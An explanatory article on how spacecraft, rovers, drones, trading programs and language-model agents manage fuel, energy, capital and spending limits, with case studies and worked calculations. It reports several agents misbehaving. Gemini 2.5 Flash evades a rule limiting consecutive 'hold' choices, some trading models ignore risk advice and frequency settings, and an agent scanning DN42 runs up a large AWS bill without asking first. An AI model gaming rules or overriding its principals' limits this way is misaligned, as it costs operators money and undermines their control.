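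Holding the capsule steady makes sense only if the engines are firing, and they weren't. The software evidently relied on the clock and didn't check that the burn had begun. No onboard propellant limit stopped the thrusters, which kept firing until ground controllers took over and turned them off.

The controllers had noticed the problem quickly, but their commands were slow to get through. On launch day, SpaceNews reported that a handover between two relay satellites might have caused the gap in communications. NASA's review later found that radio interference had caused the mission's intermittent trouble with commands from the ground.

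By the time Starliner reached a stable orbit, it had used 25% more propellant than expected. *Stranded in Orbit* (Wall, 2019) gives the orbit's altitude as 186 to 216 kilometres, about half the station's 400 kilometres. The next day, NASA's Steve Stich told reporters that too little propellant was left even to approach the station, SpaceNews reported. But the controllers had kept enough to land, which was NASA's other requirement. Starliner landed after two days instead of the planned eight.

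The firing also wore down the thrusters. Some sensors in the heavily used thrusters began to report errors. Boeing's Jim Chilton said at the time that all the thrusters tested so far worked, but a NASA summary reported by NASASpaceflight (2026) lists the failure of ten thrusters among the consequences. An agent can therefore stay within its fuel budget and still wear out the equipment that uses the fuel.

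### Watching the rate as well as the balance

Each thruster firing was a reasonable response to wrong data. A more accurate fuel gauge would not have corrected DART's position estimate or Starliner's clock. The vending agent failed in a similar way when it counted its fees correctly while its unsold goods sat in storage.

Unexpectedly high fuel use can be a sign of a fault. Suppose a spacecraft has 60 units of fuel, must keep 20 for the return trip, and plans to use 4 in each of ten stages. If a fault doubles its use to 8 units per stage, it reaches the reserve after five stages, with half the work undone. A spacecraft that monitors only its remaining fuel would not stop until then, whereas one that pauses when use is at least 50% above plan would stop after the first stage, with 52 units left.

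Such a rule would sometimes interrupt a healthy mission just because it had reached a difficult stage. It also requires a safe way to pause and a person or system that can find the fault. People on the ground did this checking for both spacecraft, but DART's team had no way to act on it, and Starliner's team acted too late to save the docking.

### How Perseverance plans its day

Perseverance, a NASA rover that landed on Mars in February 2021, has a rechargeable battery and a generator that runs on the heat of radioactive decay. Just being awake uses more power than the generator supplies, so the rover naps during the day to recharge. It has to be awake for most activities, and for many it also has to heat its motors or instruments first. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that engineers find it hard to predict how much energy an activity will use, mainly because they can't predict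 exactly how long it will take or how cold it will be.

Operators of earlier rovers gave every activity a fixed start time and a generous time allowance. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) cites a study of the Curiosity rover in which activities took 28% less time than allotted on average. The rover often sat idle until the next scheduled start, using energy just to stay awake.

Since October 2023, a planner on board Perseverance has set the rover's schedule. People still choose the activities, rank them by priority and specify when each may take place. They also set limits, which can include a minimum battery charge at any time and a minimum charge when the next plan takes over. The second limit prevents one day's plan from leaving too little energy for the next.

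The planner works in three steps:

1. It projects the battery's charge over the day, with one rate of change while the rover is awake and another while it is asleep.
2. It takes the activities in order of priority and looks for a time when each one, including any heating, would respect all the limits. If it finds one, it fixes the activity there and moves on to the next.
3. During the day, a second program starts activities early if the rover is ready, or delays them if it isn't. If an activity is delayed too long, fails, or ends much earlier or later than expected, the planner makes a new schedule.

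Suppose the battery has 30 points of charge above its minimum, and ignore recharging. The plan contains, in order of priority, a drive expected to use 20 points, a rock analysis that needs 12 and a weather measurement that needs 8. The planner schedules the drive, leaves out the rock analysis because only 10 points remain, and adds the weather measurement. If the drive then uses only 14 points, 16 remain. The planner then makes a new schedule that includes the rock analysis and drops the weather measurement, which no longer fits.

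The planner never moves an activity once it has placed it, so it can miss a schedule that would fit more in. Parjan and Gaines explain that this saves computing time on the rover's 133-megahertz processor, which also has to run everything else. The engineers also proved that the planner always finishes its calculation, which isn't guaranteed for a language-model agent that plans by writing out its reasoning.

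### Results on Mars

By 25 September 2025, the planner had controlled the rover for 656 Martian days. It had made 10,688 schedules, about 16 a day, and executed 11,864 activities, while the rover drove 17.4 kilometres and collected eight rock cores. No fault forced the operators to return to fixed schedules. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) counts 25 problem reports connected with the new system by early 2025, out of 159 for the whole mission. Six of the 25 involved failed activities.

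Operators can also mark an activity as optional, so the rover does it only if energy and time are left over. In an informal analysis of more than 300 Martian days, the rover completed 96% of these activities, which added about 7.7% to the planned work. Chien considers it more valuable that the rover needs fewer days for recharging and moves on to the next site sooner, because it finishes its work with more charge.

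Under the reserve rule, operators can't plan a drive so long that the predicted charge falls below 40%. On Mars, the rover usually has more charge than predicted, so it can often drive for longer than the prediction would allow. The drive commands can include a cutoff that ends the drive if the measured charge falls too low.

The planner has saved more energy than the operators can easily use. Their model still underestimates the rover's charge, so they schedule too little work. When the battery fills up, the planner keeps the computer on to prevent overcharging, and this uses up some of the energy that the naps saved. Waldram suggests more accurate power models, more optional activities and letting the battery run lower. A search agent that leaves most of its searches unused has the same problem, but here the caution comes from the people who write the plan.

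The laboratory that built the planner produced these results, and it had no second rover running on fixed schedules for comparison. The 7.7% gain also depends on how many optional activities the operators chose to include. But the results cover almost two years of real work, while most tests of language-model agents last minutes or hours.

### When a drone should turn back

A drone's reserve rule is simpler, because its most important remaining step is always the flight home. The software estimates how much energy that flight would take, adds a margin, and turns the drone around when the battery has only that much left. The estimate for a flight straight into the wind is

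energy to return = P × d/(v − w) + landing

where P is the power the drone uses in flight, d is the distance home, v is its speed through the air and w is the speed of the headwind.

Suppose a drone with a new 100-watt-hour battery is 3 kilometres from home. It uses 200 watts and flies at 10 metres per second. In still air, the flight home takes 300 seconds and uses 16.7 watt-hours. Against a headwind of 4 metres per second, it takes 500 seconds and uses 27.8 watt-hours. A one-minute landing adds 3.3, for a total of 31.1 watt-hours.

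The outward flight is a poor guide to the energy needed for the return. With the same wind behind it, the drone flew the 3 kilometres out in 214 seconds and used only 11.9 watt-hours. If it had kept only that much for the return, it would have had less than half of what it needed.

Adding a 20% margin raises the reserve to 37.3 watt-hours, so the drone should turn back when its new battery is at 37%. An old battery that holds only 85 watt-hours when full contains 31.7 at the same percentage, which is barely enough. With the old battery, the drone should turn back at 44%.

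A single margin may not cover two problems at once. If the headwind rises to 5 metres per second, the flight and landing take 36.7 watt-hours. The drone with the new battery still gets home, but the one with the old battery runs out about 150 metres short if it also turned back at 37%. Designers can avoid this by measuring the battery's real capacity and updating the wind estimate during the flight.

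A good rule recalculates the reserve as the drone moves. Some rules instead trigger the return at a fixed percentage of charge, which is easier to build and test. But a 25% threshold would be too low at 3 kilometres in the original wind. At 300 metres, where the flight home, the landing and the margin take 7.3 watt-hours, it would end the flight with far more charge than necessary. A good rule also needs a second trigger that lands the drone at the nearest safe place, while it still has power, if it can no longer get home.

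All of this depends on an accurate gauge. DART's propellant count was too low by about 30% of a full tank, which happened to be the safe direction. If the drone's gauge read too high by the same amount, it would show 37% with only 7% left, enough for about two minutes of flight.

### A language model in charge of a robot

In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) at Andon Labs tested what happens when a language model makes the decisions for a small wheeled robot built on the base of a robot vacuum. Ordinary software handled obstacle avoidance and mapping. The model chose from a list of actions, such as driving a certain distance, taking a photo, checking the battery or returning to the charging dock.

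The main task was to fetch butter from the kitchen, deliver it to a person and go back to the dock within 15 minutes. Five smaller tasks tested parts of this, such as finding a parcel or waiting until the person had taken the butter. Each model attempted every task five times, and three people did the tasks by remote control for comparison.

| Controller | Average over six tasks | Whole delivery |
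|---|---|---|
| People | 95% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 40% |
| Gemini ER 1.5 | 27% | 0% |
| Grok 4 | 23% | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7% | 0% |

With five attempts per task, a score of 40% means two successes, so the differences between the better models could easily be due to chance. The gap between models and people is much too large to be due to chance. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google trained specifically for robots, did no better than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

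The researchers started every attempt with enough charge, so the scores don't measure how well the models managed the battery. Most failures came from poor navigation or from not waiting for people. Grok 4, for example, once headed back to the dock six seconds after announcing that the butter had arrived.

The best-known battery failure happened earlier, while the researchers were still developing the test. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was controlling the robot when the battery ran low and the charging dock malfunctioned. After the first failed attempt to dock, the model reported 19% charge and suggested checking that the robot could see the dock. After the second, it recommended that a person step in. Both suggestions were sensible, but the harness just repeated the instruction to dock after each one.

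After more than twenty repetitions, the model was producing pages of mock error messages, jokes about robot therapy and song lyrics about docking. It still listed the battery at 19%, and the voltage and current matched its first reports to two decimal places, so it may have been copying old readings instead of taking new ones.

This was a single incident, and because the dock was broken, no decision by the model could have recharged the battery. But the model could have stopped trying, and the harness could have called for help after a few failures. Sharrock and colleagues couldn't reproduce the behaviour in newer models, though Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt to charge. They also tried a few exchanges in which a low battery put pressure on models to do something improper, and the models responded in different ways.

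### Why machines usually keep their reserves

Spacecraft, drones and language models have no common measure of compliance, but the machines in these cases have several advantages that most language-model agents lack.

A robot can usually measure how much of a resource it has left. Perseverance can compare its predicted charge with its actual charge many times a day and correct its schedule, while a language model has no built-in meter for tokens or time. But measurement alone isn't enough. The Butter-Bench robot had a working battery gauge, and the model controlling it still kept repeating an action that had no chance of success.

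The limit is also outside the part of the system that pursues the task. Perseverance's planner can move or drop activities, but it can't lower the minimum charge to fit in another one. DART's retirement routine took over regardless of how close the spacecraft was to finishing its tests. On the Butter-Bench robot, by contrast, returning to the dock was one of the actions the model could choose. Spending caps can limit software agents in a similar way, but someone has to add them, whereas running out of propellant stops a spacecraft from maneuvering even if no one has set a limit.

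Engineers have also spent decades studying how such machines fail. After DART, the investigators recommended testing what happens when a part works badly, as well as when it stops working, and giving spacecraft a collision sensor that doesn't depend on the main navigation system. NASA's first review of the Starliner flight listed 61 corrective actions, and the final count was 80 recommendations. Perseverance's planner took seven years from the start of development to regular use. Its first release had to satisfy 154 requirements, and engineers tried it on Mars three times, at first for only about half an hour, before relying on it.

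A rover repeats the same kinds of activity, so its engineers can learn what each one uses. They tested the planner on plans that Perseverance had already executed. A coding agent, by contrast, often starts a job that nobody has done before, so a reserve rule like the drone's would need a much larger margin.

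## Trading systems: capital, leverage and loss limits

A trading program can borrow, unlike a drone, which can use only the energy in its battery. The program can therefore lose its own money many times faster than an agent that runs a shop on a fixed sum, and it may end up owing more than it had.

### Borrowed money and falls from the peak

A trader's capital is the money it owns. A position is a holding that gains or loses value as a price moves. A long position gains when the price rises, and a short position gains when it falls. A position limit caps the size of a position, and a loss limit closes a position or stops all trading after a certain loss. Leverage is the size of a position divided by the trader's own money in it.

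Suppose an agent puts up $1,000 and borrows $9,000 to buy $10,000 of shares, a leverage of 10. If the price falls by 10%, the shares are worth $9,000. The agent owes all of that to the lender, so its stake is gone. Without the loan, the same fall would have cost it $100. At leverage L, a fall of 1/L wipes out the stake, so at a leverage of 20, a fall of 5% is enough.

Lenders usually act before that point. A stockbroker issues a margin call, which is a demand for more money, and sells the shares if the borrower doesn't provide it. Many crypto exchanges skip the demand and close the position automatically, which traders call liquidation. The loss is then final, even if the price later recovers.

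Drawdown is the fall from an account's highest balance. An account that grows from $10,000 to $15,000 and then drops to $9,000 has lost 10% of its starting money, but its drawdown is 40%. If an account nearly collapses and then recovers, the loss appears in its drawdown history but may not be visible in its final balance.

An agent can lose money on a trade that stays within every limit, so a loss doesn't in itself mean that it ignored its budget. A trade that breaks a limit can also make a profit.

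### How Knight Capital lost count

On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital Americas lost control of an automated trading system for 45 minutes, which cost it over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's order router received "parent" orders from customers and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges. Each parent order set a budget of shares, so the router had to count the shares already traded and stop when the order was filled. An old function called Power Peg included a counter for this. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

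In July 2012, Knight set out to replace Power Peg with new code on the router's eight servers. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth activated Power Peg. Without a working counter, that server kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but didn't pass this information to the router.

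The router produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and about $3.15 billion of short positions.

Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and contained the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit, lagged when trading was heavy and couldn't stop orders. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those too.

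Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million per second. At that rate they would have passed the account's $2 million limit within a second, so the limit could have helped only if it had stopped the orders automatically.

### The market access rule

The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, already required automatic limits of this kind. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, and it requires brokers with access to exchanges to check orders before sending them.

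| What the rule requires | What Knight lacked |
|---|---|
| Block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit | A firm-wide limit that could stop orders |
| Block erroneous orders, such as duplicates or orders of an abnormal price or size | A comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and a procedure for halting the router |
| Keep a written description of the controls | A complete and accurate description |
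| Review the controls regularly, with a yearly certificate from the chief executive | Reviews that considered a router malfunction, and a certificate that the controls complied |

The capital check would have helped most because it works whatever the cause of the fault. Knight did check orders, but mostly before they reached the router, which then created millions more. To catch such orders, a check has to come after the last component that can create them.

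According to the SEC (2013), Knight Capital paid $12 million to settle the first case under the market access rule, without admitting or denying the findings. The rule also covers trading that customers direct themselves, and the requirements the SEC describes are the same whether a person or a program chose the trade. But they don't prevent bad trades, so an agent can lose its customer's whole account without exceeding a credit or capital limit.

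### Alpha Arena

In October 2025 the startup Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* reports that every two or three minutes, each model received prices and the state of its account, but no news and no record of its earlier decisions. Each model could take long or short positions in six cryptocurrencies through perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow a coin's price and allow leverage.

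In one trade, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had $10,259 in its account and used about $3,300 of it, with 20x leverage, to open a $67,000 Bitcoin position. A 5% fall in the price would have wiped out the stake, but the exchange would have liquidated the position after a fall of 3.75%. The agent set a stop-loss, an instruction to sell if the price fell 1.5% below what it had paid. That sale would have lost about $1,000, a tenth of the account. Bitcoin instead rose to the agent's target price in just under 16 hours, for a gain of about $1,800 before fees.

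The contest ended on 3 November, after about 17 days. The final balances come from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

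Together the models lost 30% of their money. The ranking depended heavily on the closing date. On 31 October, according to Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* (2025), DeepSeek led with $14,764 and Qwen had $13,121. DeepSeek then lost 29% of its balance in three days.

The same snapshot lists leverage of 12.9 for DeepSeek and 16.7 for Qwen. Qwen had paid $1,565 in fees, or 16% of its starting money, and DeepSeek had paid $568. Leverage raises fees relative to the account's size because exchanges charge them on the whole position. At 0.05% each way, opening and closing a $67,000 position costs $67, so a hundred such trades would use up two-thirds of a $10,000 account.

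In Nof1's early trials, agents traded so often for small gains that fees dominated their results. Nof1 responded by introducing leverage, asking for fewer and larger positions, and tying position size to the model's stated confidence. This saved on fees but may have added risk, since Nof1 also found that confidence seemed unrelated to trading performance. Qwen, routinely the most confident model, took the largest positions and won, but betting more on equally uncertain trades also makes a model more likely to finish last.

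A later round moved to US technology stocks. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that eight models entered four two-week contests, with $10,000 each per contest. The contests tested different conditions, such as defensive trading or high leverage. The models lost about a third of the money overall, and only six of the 32 results were profitable. The best result came from Grok 4.20, which made 158 trades in a contest where it could see how its rivals were doing. Qwen made 1,418 trades under the same prompt. In May 2026, Nof1 was preparing a second season in which models could search the web and take several steps before trading.

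### How much of a result is luck

Winning a trading contest is weak evidence of a model's skill. ThinkAdvisor reports that the blog Flat Circle compared 11 trading contests between AI models and found that every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. If six models each had an independent one-in-five chance of making a profit, at least one would do so in 74% of contests.

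The results aren't independent, because the models trade the same assets over the same weeks. A model that mostly takes long positions will look skilful in a rising market. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely took short positions, so its result depended heavily on which way prices moved during those 17 days. Testing on past prices would cover more market periods, but a model's training data may include what happened next.

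In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) measured how much results vary without any difference in skill. Their company runs trading agents that users set up themselves. Agents with identical prompt templates produced results about $3,500 apart. Changing the schedule of otherwise identical agents by 15 minutes turned an $88 loss into a $21 gain in one case, and a $17 gain into a $38 loss in another.

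In a replay of 416 recorded situations, three leading models showed no measurable difference in decision quality. The replay cost $8.25 with Qwen3.7-plus but $203.61, about 2% of a $10,000 account, with Claude Fable 5.

Live contests are better at showing how agents behave, because a model makes hundreds of decisions even in a short one. A ninefold difference in the number of trades between models given the same prompt is hard to attribute to luck, and more trades mean higher fees. In *When Agents Trade* (2025), a live benchmark on stocks and cryptocurrencies, the harness (the software framework around the model) affected risk-taking more than the model did. But the benchmark's designers built different attitudes to risk into some of the harnesses, so a large difference was to be expected. In *CLQT*, Qu and Chen (2026) found that agents did not clearly beat a stock index after costs, and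 they argue that a benchmark should diagnose how an agent reached its result instead of ranking returns from one period.

### How much to stake on a good bet

An agent can forecast well and still ruin its account by staking too much. This is easiest to see in a prediction market, where a contract pays $1 if a stated outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. The Kelly rule gives the share of an account to stake if the aim is the fastest long-run growth:

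f = (p − c)/(1 − c)

where p is the probability that the contract pays out and c is its price in dollars. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) includes a real example from Raven-Agent, a trading system built around a language model. In March 2026, a contract that paid out if crude oil stayed below $100 until the end of the month cost 34.6 cents. The agent put the probability at 82%, so the rule gives (0.82 − 0.346)/(1 − 0.346) = 72.5% of the account. The agent proposed a quarter of that, a common precaution.

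Suppose the true probability in such bets is only 50%. The bet is still good, because the agent pays 34.6 cents for something worth 50 cents on average. If it stakes 72.5% of its account, a win multiplies the account by 2.37 and a loss multiplies it by 0.275. After one win and one loss, it has only 65% of its original money. With a stake of 15%, it would have 109%. A position limit therefore protects an overconfident agent from losing money by staking too much, even when its bets are good.

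*Beyond Forecasting* tests this by replaying Raven-Agent's recorded forecasts with different rules for the stakes. With $10 on each of 42 trades, the agent lost 4.7%. With the full system's stakes, it made a profit, with a 95% interval of 3.8 to 30%. When each stake was proportional to the gap between the agent's estimate and the market price, it lost money, with an interval of 29 to 72%. The forecasts were the same each time, so the differences came from how the agent used its capital. But 42 trades is a small sample, and the full system's developers ran the test.

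### Losing money within the limits

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi, a US prediction market, for 57 days. The harness blocked any order that would put more than 15% of the account into one market or cost more than the available cash, so the models couldn't borrow.

| Model | Return | Largest drawdown | Trades |
|---|---|---|---|
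| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 16.3% | 361 |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −20.0% | 30.9% | 424 |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 18.4% | 452 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 25.9% | 886 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 30.8% | 664 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 30.8% | 129 |

Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.2 lost almost the same amount overall, but Grok had been up 15.5% in early February and then lost nearly a third of its balance. GPT-5.2's published drawdown must be too low or must exclude the starting balance, because an account that ends 20.5% below its start has a drawdown of at least 20.5%. *StockBench* (2025) also scores agents on both return and drawdown.

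Every loss in the table came from trades that the limits allowed. A 15% cap prevents an agent from losing everything in one market, but the agent can still spread its money across bad bets in seven markets. The same models lost only 1.1% on average over four weeks on a second exchange, Polymarket, where they could choose any market, although one model never traded.

An enforced cap, like a cut-off in training, doesn't show whether the models would have stayed within it on their own. A count of blocked orders would be more informative. *Beyond Forecasting* reports that the models in Prediction Arena often ignored the risk advice in their prompts and that only the enforced limits held.

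An agent may also follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. In one of Nof1's trials, a rule barred Gemini 2.5 Flash from choosing "hold" more than three times in a row. The model complained about the rule in its reasoning, issued a new trading plan to interrupt the sequence, and went back to holding.

### Leverage that ignores the market

Barton and colleagues examined 6,400 positions that their agents closed in June and July 2026, most of them traded with simulated money at live prices. They sorted the positions into six groups by how much the price had been moving beforehand. Median leverage was exactly 5 in every group, although prices in the most volatile group moved 5.7 times as much as in the least volatile.

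At leverage of 5, a 20% fall in price loses the whole stake. If hourly price changes are independent, the typical daily move was about 1.5% in the calmest group and 8.6% in the most volatile. A 20% fall in a day would be almost impossible in the calmest group but only a little over twice the typical move in the most volatile. To take the same risk in the most volatile group as in the calmest, an agent would have had to cut its leverage from 5 to about 0.9. Liquidation ended 0.7% of positions in the calmest group and 4.3% in the most volatile. Across all positions, 3.2% ended in liquidation, but these accounted for 74% of gross losses. The problem would probably be worse with real money, because the simulator liquidated positions about twice as late as the exchange would have.

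When users named a leverage figure in their strategy, the leverage that agents chose followed it closely, with a correlation of 0.84. Users could also set trading frequency with a slider, but agents often traded far more than the slider allowed when the written strategy called for it.

The developers tried requiring agents to calculate and state how far the price could move before liquidation, but the agents chose the same position sizes. They complied in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position. Their positions ended in liquidation 5.8% of the time when they had stated the distance and 1.2% when they hadn't. Barton and colleagues suggest that agents stated it mainly when they were trading aggressively, so the comparison doesn't show that stating it caused more liquidations.

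A fixed rule that closed every position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain worked better. It improved the average result by 0.39% of the position's value, and about 60% of that improvement came from preventing liquidations. None of the 16 exit rules tested made the agents profitable, which is consistent with a loss limit reducing losses on bad trades without making those trades profitable. The limit also has to be in place when the position opens. During one 48-hour period, a software error left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders. Barton and colleagues recommend using a single order to open and protect a position.

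### Agents at the brokers

Ordinary customers can now let agents trade for them. Robinhood, a US broker with about 27 million funded customers, introduced agent trading for shares in May 2026 and later extended it to options. In *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, Wang and Saxena (2026) reviewed 26 options-trading agents and broker interfaces, 22 of which could place orders. According to public documentation, ten of the 22 enforced some limit outside the model before an order went out, and four enforced a maximum loss. Seventeen of the 26 could trade without a person's approval.

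Limiting the size of an options order may do little to limit the loss. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price. Suppose an agent sells a put at $100 per share and buys another at $95 as protection, receiving $1 per share overall. If the share price collapses, the agent loses $5 per share on the pair, less the $1 it received, or $400 in total. If it sells the $100 put alone and still receives $1 per share, it can lose $99 per share, or $9,900. A cap of one contract allows both trades, so the software has to calculate the largest possible loss before it accepts the order.

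Who performs the check also matters. The broker tastytrade requires a trial run before each order an agent places, but the same agent requests the trial run and then confirms the order within 60 seconds. Wang and Saxena point out that this shows only that the agent's two requests match.

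## Incident reports: agents that ran up large bills

Unlike a broker, which can reject an order that is too large, a cloud provider usually starts whatever servers a customer requests and charges for them afterwards. An agent with a key to a cloud account can therefore spend a great deal before anyone objects. Most public knowledge of such bills comes from blog posts and news stories. In the best documented case, an agent tried to scan a hobby network in May 2026.

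### The agent that tried to scan DN42

DN42 is a network whose members practise running the internet's routing systems over private links between their own machines. Lan Tian's *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026) recounts how an agent asked to join on 9 May, on behalf of a user called JertLinc, to "create an index of the network". It asked the administrators to do the registration because its instructions barred it from writing code in repositories. It gave a deadline of the following week, when its key to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, would expire.

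The administrators did not intend to do the work for the agent, so they referred it to the registration guide and told it to ask its owner for permission. The owner agreed, according to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post drafted with AI help and based largely on Lan Tian's account. Later that day the agent submitted a registration that included a plan to scan all of fd00::/8, a block of private internet addresses, every hour at 100 gigabits per second. The agent called this plan "unobtrusive", although many members' links carry only 0.1 to 1 gigabit per second.

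The agent had picked five large AWS servers, each with 48 virtual processors and a 22.5-gigabit connection. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* adds that it also set up load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, and then duplicated the whole installation by repeatedly reapplying its deployment template, the file that tells AWS what to create. One DN42 member later mentioned 30 servers.

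No number of servers would have been enough. The block contains 2¹²⁰ addresses. A single subnet of the standard size has 2⁶⁴, and the smallest possible probe is 48 bytes, or 384 bits. At 100 gigabits per second, probing one subnet would take

2⁶⁴ ÷ (10¹¹ ÷ 384) ≈ 7 × 10¹⁰ seconds,

or about 2,200 years, and the block has room for 2⁵⁶ such subnets. An index of the addresses that members actually use is a much smaller job. DN42 members estimated that it would fit on a rented server at $5 a month, InfoQ reports.

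While the administrators considered the plan, the agent reminded them several times that its servers were standing by and "consuming credits with each passing hour". It had therefore noticed the expense, but used it to urge them to hurry. It could have switched the servers off until they answered.

The operator stopped the agent after about 24 hours, citing "much charges on card". The bill was $6,531.30, or about $270 an hour. At that average rate, the agent would have used up a $100 budget in 22 minutes. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

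DN42's members may have caused some of the cost. After reading the plan, they quietly agreed to waste the agent's tokens and AWS money. They asked it to calculate how long its scan would take and had it build a website that listed each participant's "happiness level". One member sent it to a page of machine-generated nonsense, which the agent recognised as random words.

The messages and the registration request were public, so the agent's behaviour is well documented. The bill is less certain, because the figure comes from the operator, who was asking DN42's members for cryptocurrency donations to cover it. One member had suspected a scam from the first message, partly because of the deadline.

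The agent's request doesn't mention a budget, and InfoQ reports that its operator gave it full AWS access and a deadline, so it did not disobey a spending limit. It obeyed the one restriction it reported, which was on writing code, and asked for permission before going further. It might also have obeyed a rule to ask before renting a server. The agent still showed poor judgement, since a human contractor would be unlikely to rent five large servers for a hobby project without asking the client first.

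The operator concluded in the chat logs that "next time a better agent is needed", and also decided to give a smaller agent a restricted key and a scanning limit of 100 megabits per second, a thousandth of the rate originally planned. A restricted key would have held the cost down even with the original agent.

### Loops that nobody stopped

The DN42 agent's spending was high from the moment it deployed its servers. In a retry loop, by contrast, each step is cheap, and the bill grows only because the loop never ends. *An Expensive Little Snafu*, by the blogger artlu, describes a small example. artlu had asked an agent harness to read in a large text file, but the call to the model never succeeded. artlu found another way to do the job and forgot about it, but the harness kept finding the failed file and trying again in the background.

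The account had a daily allowance of credits, with a more expensive pay-as-you-go service as a backup. The retry loop used up each day's credits in about half an hour, then ran on the backup for the other 23.5 hours. This went on for about a week and cost a couple of hundred dollars. Without the backup, the loop would have run for only about half an hour a day.

A few retries are reasonable, since many failures are temporary. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a job is impossible, and that otherwise each attempt succeeds 80% of the time. After one failure, the chance that the job is impossible rises to 36%, and after three it is

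0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2³) = 93%.

After five failures it is 99.7%, but something has to keep count of the failures. If the harness sends the same request each time without a record of earlier attempts, the model can't tell whether this is the first attempt or the thousandth. The Butter-Bench harness also kept repeating one instruction, but the model could see the earlier failures.

A much larger bill at Amazon may have had the same cause. The company spent $1.8 million on a project that used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to match author information with product listings, according to TechSpot's *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project* (2026). The project failed, and nobody noticed the overrun for five months. The Financial Times first reported the story, citing people familiar with an internal meeting on 28 July 2026, according to *Amazon dépense par erreur 1,8 M$ en utilisant une IA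 Claude*. Loupia's *Chez Amazon, certains projets IA ont dépassé leur budget de… 860 %* (2026) reports that Amazon confirmed the overrun and that projects in financial auditing and logistics had also gone over budget.

An overrun of 860% means the project spent 9.6 times its budget, so the budget must have been about $190,000. If the project spent the $1.8 million evenly over five months, it exceeded its budget after about 16 days.

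The only detailed explanation comes from *亚马逊员工让AI写代码误烧1215万元* (2026), a story that a user reposted on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. It says that an engineer used Claude to write the matching program, that the program had no limit on its calls to the model and kept repeating its requests, and that the team had no alarm for rising costs. It also mentions another project that ran up an unexpected $540,000. The story is weak evidence for the cause, but it would explain how such an ordinary task became so expensive.

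If the explanation is right, the case provides little evidence about how agents handle budgets, because a conventional program would have made the calls and the model may have seen only one batch of listings at a time. The project had a budget, but nothing in the reports suggests that anyone told the model the figure. Knight Capital's router, which had no language model, also kept sending orders because its counter no longer worked.

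Security specialists take a similar view of their field. Kutscher (2026), in *New Mandiant AI security report*, writes that the most pressing problems come mostly from basic flaws in how companies build their systems and seldom from new, AI-specific attacks.

### A wallet that refills

An automatic top-up removes the spending limit of a prepaid balance, because the service no longer stops when the money runs out. *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, set up a token wallet that charged his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out. While directing a coding project from his phone at dinner, he checked his usage and found that he had spent $1,000 that weekend.

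Many of Maxio's employees have spending limits and need approval to exceed them, but Jenkins does not. He doesn't appear to have set a budget for the agent either. He blames some of the waste on the agent's mistakes and some on himself, because he kept approving suggestions that took the work in a direction he didn't want. He was also using expensive models for simple work. Since the overspending was partly his own, a display of the remaining balance might have been more useful to him than to the agent.

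A refill can also mislead an agent that does watch its balance. An agent with $40 left may hurry to finish, but if the balance then rises to $1,040, it may reasonably conclude that it has more to spend, although the owner hasn't decided to allow more spending. artlu's daily credits caused a milder form of the same problem, since each day's credits paid for another half-hour of failed attempts before the backup took over.

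### When agents start other agents

An agent can also multiply its spending by starting sub-agents to do parts of the task. Suppose an agent with a $10 limit starts ten sub-agents, each with its own $10 limit, and each of those starts ten more with the same limit. There are now 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 agents, which can spend $1,110 between them without any one exceeding its limit. A balance that counts only an agent's own tokens would not show this combined spending.

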